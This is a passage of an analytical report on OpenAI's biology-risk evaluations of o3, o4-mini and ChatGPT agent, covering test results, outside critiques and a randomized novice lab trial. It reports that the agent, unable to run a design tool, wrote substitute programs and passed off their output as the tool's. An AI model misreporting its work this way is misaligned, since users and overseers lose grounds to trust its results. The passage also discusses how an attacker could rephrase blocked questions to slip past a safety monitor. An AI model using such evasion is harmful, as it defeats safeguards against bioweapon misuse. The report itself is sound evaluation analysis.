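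OpenAI warns that online discussion of the published set the test is based on could still have helped the models. A score near 42% also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, by the same calculation as for deep research. OpenAI does not say in the text how far above the median o3 scored, so a narrow lead could be luck.

On tacit knowledge, browsing raised the launch version of o3 by 7% but did nothing for o4-mini.

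OpenAI does not give the indicative thresholds for any of the four tests or say whether a model crossed one. If beating a typical expert were enough, o3 would have crossed the threshold on ProtocolQA, and GPT-4o would have crossed it on virology long before. OpenAI must therefore have set the thresholds higher, perhaps at the expert consensus, or relied on judgment to discount the scores. Outsiders could check a fixed threshold against the results, but not a judgment that OpenAI does not explain.

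OpenAI changed the rules a day before the release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The change also raises the question of whether o3 would have been rated High under version 1. The two definitions are similar enough for novices that the rating would probably have been the same, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell about experts and novel threats. The experts who tested deep research in February found no High result, but that model ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI reported no similar test of the finished one.

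### Four tests instead of ten

In January, OpenAI had listed ten main biology tests for o3-mini, one without results, but it listed only four for o3 and o4-mini. The tests no longer listed include BioLP-Bench, the open-ended questions on tacit knowledge, the laboratory assistant tasks and both studies with human experts. The remaining four are all question sets that a model can answer without human participants, which fits the new emphasis on automated tests.

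Some of the missing tests were weak, but two of the remaining tests were no longer informative, so the published case for rating the models below High depended mostly on ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge questions.

The gap is clearest for models that use tools. As an example of how it measures biological risk, OpenAI says in the framework that its "current evaluations" cover both useful information and direct use of relevant tools, such as ordering materials online. The card it published the next day has no biology test of direct tool use, although o3 and o4-mini could browse the web and run code.

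OpenAI also reported no human study and no deep dive in biology. Its new, more precise definition of High depends on how much better novices do with the model than with the tools of 2021. None of the four question sets measures that directly. The trial OpenAI ran in 2024 was closer to what the definition describes than the evidence it published in April.

OpenAI had given the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access for biology tests, but the card has no results from either.

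### A monitor that blocks dangerous answers

Because neither model reached High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report. It still added a new safeguard before the release, a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical risks. The monitor works alongside the model's own refusals and can block a response. OpenAI already used a similar one for image generation in GPT-4o. Adding the new monitor early was sensible given the warning, since it would limit the damage if the rating turned out to be too low.

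To test the monitor, OpenAI used conversations from red-teamers who had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help. The red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of these and caught the other 98.7%. OpenAI does not report how many harmless conversations the monitor would have blocked, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 309.

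OpenAI also acknowledges that the simulation did not cover users who change their approach after a block. The red-teamers had already finished their conversations, so they could not react to the monitor. A real attacker could rephrase a blocked question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

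Real attempts are not independent. The monitor might catch every version of one question and miss every version of another. OpenAI might also ban the user long before the fiftieth attempt, and a single answer may not be worth much to an attacker. OpenAI says it relies on additional human monitoring for attackers who adapt, but it gives no figures for how quickly or how often the human monitors catch them.

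## Outside tests, criticism and the July 2025 change to High

OpenAI chose and scored all four biology tests in its April system card. That month, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published their own virology test, on which o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Critics were already arguing about what such scores mean.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot complex virology procedures. It has 322 questions with text and images, according to eWeek, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, gives 279. The questions cover practical knowledge, some of it tacit. The writers aimed for answers that nobody could find online and left out explicitly hazardous material.

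*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. o3 averaged 43.8%, the best score of any model. It outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on questions from that person's speciality.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the text-only VCT questions, o3 again scored twice as high as the experts. The human scores presumably came from the same virologists as before, so this confirms o3's result more than the human baseline.

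OpenAI does not say whether the VCT overlaps with the 350 SecureBio questions in its own virology test, on which the average human score was 40%. The human averages are too far apart for the two to be the same test given under the same conditions. OpenAI's single-answer format makes guessing easier, which may explain part of the gap.

The VCT result makes o3 look stronger than OpenAI's card did, since in the card even GPT-4o had passed the human baseline. But the VCT measures knowledge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against reading it as a measure of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. A high score is also not the same as competence in a laboratory, since the virologists who took the test missed nearly four questions in five and are presumably still competent in one.

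### Government testers and shorter deadlines

The April card omits the biology findings of the US and UK government institutes, although both had broad access to o3 and o4-mini. Both could test cyber and biological capabilities, and the UK institute could also test chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The card does summarise work by three other organisations on autonomy, deception and cybersecurity.

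In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", and gave the o3 card as an example. Biology findings were relevant to a model that OpenAI considered close to High. The institutes may have wanted to keep these findings confidential, which would be reasonable for this subject, but OpenAI does not say so.

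The missing results matter because a developer has a reason to test lightly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published biology tests of eight AI companies. They noted that a worrying result leads to extra safety work and delay, and suggested that readers might place more trust in outside testers such as the two government institutes.

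The time allowed for safety testing was also disputed. On 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called this "reckless".

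The o3 card partly supports the report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested o3 and o4-mini in 15 days, with only a subset of OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI says it ran automated tests throughout training and again on the launch candidates, so testing was not limited to the last few days. This answers the complaint for question sets, but not for testing by experts, who need time to learn what a model can do.

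*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti's 2024 post about o1-preview, gave an example of how much difference time can make. Several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a Google cybersecurity team connected it to specialised tools and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. Nobody has shown a jump of that size in biology, but a short test could easily miss one.

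### Could the tests rule out High?

Righetti's main argument was that a test can show a model doesn't help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it. He didn't think OpenAI's tests of o1-preview met both conditions. On the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81%, about the same as experts with internet access. It did much worse than experts on a test of planning DNA experiments, but he thought that test might be harder than some of the work a novice would need to do. He couldn't tell whether o1-preview was High, and wasn't sure OpenAI could either.

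o3 did not clearly fail any of the four tests in the April card. It fell short of the expert consensus on two of them, but a model can do worse than a group of scientists and still be a great help to a beginner.

Righetti also worried that a model's score alone is weak evidence of what a person can do with the model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%. In a later report, GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what seemed to be the same kind of test. Righetti noted that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the reports, and refusals may also have lowered the score. The comparison is therefore unreliable, but it suggests why the lack of a human study in April mattered.

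Brent and McKelvey (2025) went much further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where they argued that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They first posted the paper in June 2025, and the research organisation RAND published the final version in December. From several cases, including that of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, they drew up a list of what makes a technical project succeed, all of which a model can put into words. They then held conversations with three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA.

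If they are right, OpenAI's mistake goes back well before April 2025, because it had rated GPT-4o Low. But their evidence does not show that a novice could follow the guidance. They judged the text of the conversations, and one man's success with explosives is weak evidence about how many others would have failed, or about work with living cells. Their argument is stronger as a challenge to OpenAI's January claim about laboratory skills than as proof that the models were already High.

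Ho and Berg were more cautious about high scores, which they considered ambiguous, though they thought a low score was good evidence of low risk. They considered the VCT the most informative of the common public tests because it covers tacit knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens. They thought less of ProtocolQA because its artificial errors may not resemble real ones and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

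They also described two obstacles that written tests barely measure, the physical skill people gain from laboratory work and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought neither objection was decisive, because virologists did not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other bottlenecks, and many people already have access to laboratories. Overall, they thought the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but that nobody could rule it out.

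The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. In May 2025, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold similar to OpenAI's. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified. OpenAI had faced similar uncertainty in April but rated its models below its threshold. It also published less for others to check. Ho and Berg counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini.

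### The June warning

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI came close to conceding part of this criticism. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and can't definitively predict misuse. It said it was investing in laboratory studies of whether models help novices with harmless stand-in tasks. It also called access to laboratories and materials a barrier, though not an absolute one.

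OpenAI still placed o3 below High but now expected upcoming models to reach it, though it gave no date. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. He said the company was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know than about entirely new ones.

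Heidecke also told Axios that catching 99% of harmful uses would not be enough and that OpenAI needed something close to perfection. The monitor OpenAI added in April had a 98.7% catch rate in a simulation, so by that standard it could not have been the main protection for a High model.

### ChatGPT agent becomes the first High model in biology

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, 29 days after the warning, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution, as it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI believed that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that several recent improvements could together push a model past it, even though each might look minor.

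The scores on the four tests from April do not explain the change:

| Evidence | o3 and o4-mini, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | above 20% at all five stages | above 20% at all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | above the 40% human average | no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | o3 at 43%, just above the 42% expert median | best of the models shown, but below the median |
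| Tacit knowledge | between 63% and 80% | between 63% and 80% |
| Design of novel threats | no test reported | probing by Signature Science |
| Biology tests by outsiders | no results reported | assessment by SecureBio |
| Expert ratings of help to users | none | survey of seven experts |

OpenAI also corrected its most striking result from April, a 43% score on ProtocolQA for helpful-only o3 with browsing, which was about one question above the median scientist. After OpenAI did more work to remove contamination, the score fell below the median. With this correction, the published scores fit the April rating slightly better than they seemed to at the time, and the July decision looks more like a change in how much proof OpenAI required.

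The new evidence pointed to some added capability, mostly in finding and combining sources. Eight people from SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of the agent and judged it about equal to o3 on tasks that did not need much searching. It did no better than o3 on 25 selected VCT questions, but on ten very hard questions that depend on a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

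That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong. Another model of the same overall ability would probably have beaten o3 on them too. Also, a model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four out of ten right about 5% of the time.

SecureBio's hands-on testing is more persuasive. Two virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle several parts of a complex request at once. SecureBio concluded that the agent could reduce the practical difficulties facing a malicious user. But when the agent could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

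The experts from Signature Science found that the agent could summarise published work on novel threats, but did not find that it helped significantly in designing new ones that were both feasible and dangerous. The seven experts in OpenAI's own survey used the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it would most benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

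The evidence on novices was still mostly opinion and still fairly reassuring, but OpenAI no longer treated the lack of proof as a reason to stay below High. It could have applied the same cumulative argument to o3 in April.

Better safeguards may partly explain the change to High, because a High rating is less of an obstacle to a release once the required safeguards exist. In June, OpenAI said that it had already rolled out early versions of these safeguards with o3 and had used the experience to improve them. It doesn't say that this affected the rating.

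Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, welcomed OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence. Teran writes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI blocks direct requests for help with weapons, gives only general answers to questions that could also serve legitimate research, and watches for suspicious patterns over time. OpenAI monitors use over time because it found that a successful attacker would probably need weeks or months of help. Teran's reservation was that nobody yet knew how well these safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them.

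### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A much more direct test of whether AI helps novices was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Righetti was one of the two senior authors. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

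Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no protocols or technical help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The models included o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial was closer to a test of capability, though turning off classifiers isn't necessarily the same as using helpful-only models.

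The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit:

- 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, this difference was significant.
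- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing them. The main result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but does not rule out one that many people would call meaningful.

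Neither side's view of tacit knowledge fully explains the details. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on manual technique, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was a bigger obstacle, and there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching.

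The comparison group is a good match for OpenAI's April rating because it had the internet without AI, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. But participants could choose among several companies' models, so the results don't isolate o3's effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it lasted eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take longer. Many participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

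The trial supports keeping o3 below High more than it supports the claim that models had already enabled novices. It is also evidence against the idea that o3's expert-level VCT score translated directly into laboratory success. But OpenAI has never said how much uplift is "meaningful", so even a precise estimate of 1.4 could not settle whether the rating was right. The trial also gives little support to the High designation in July, except as a precaution, which is how OpenAI described it.

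Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them were likely to improve. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026.
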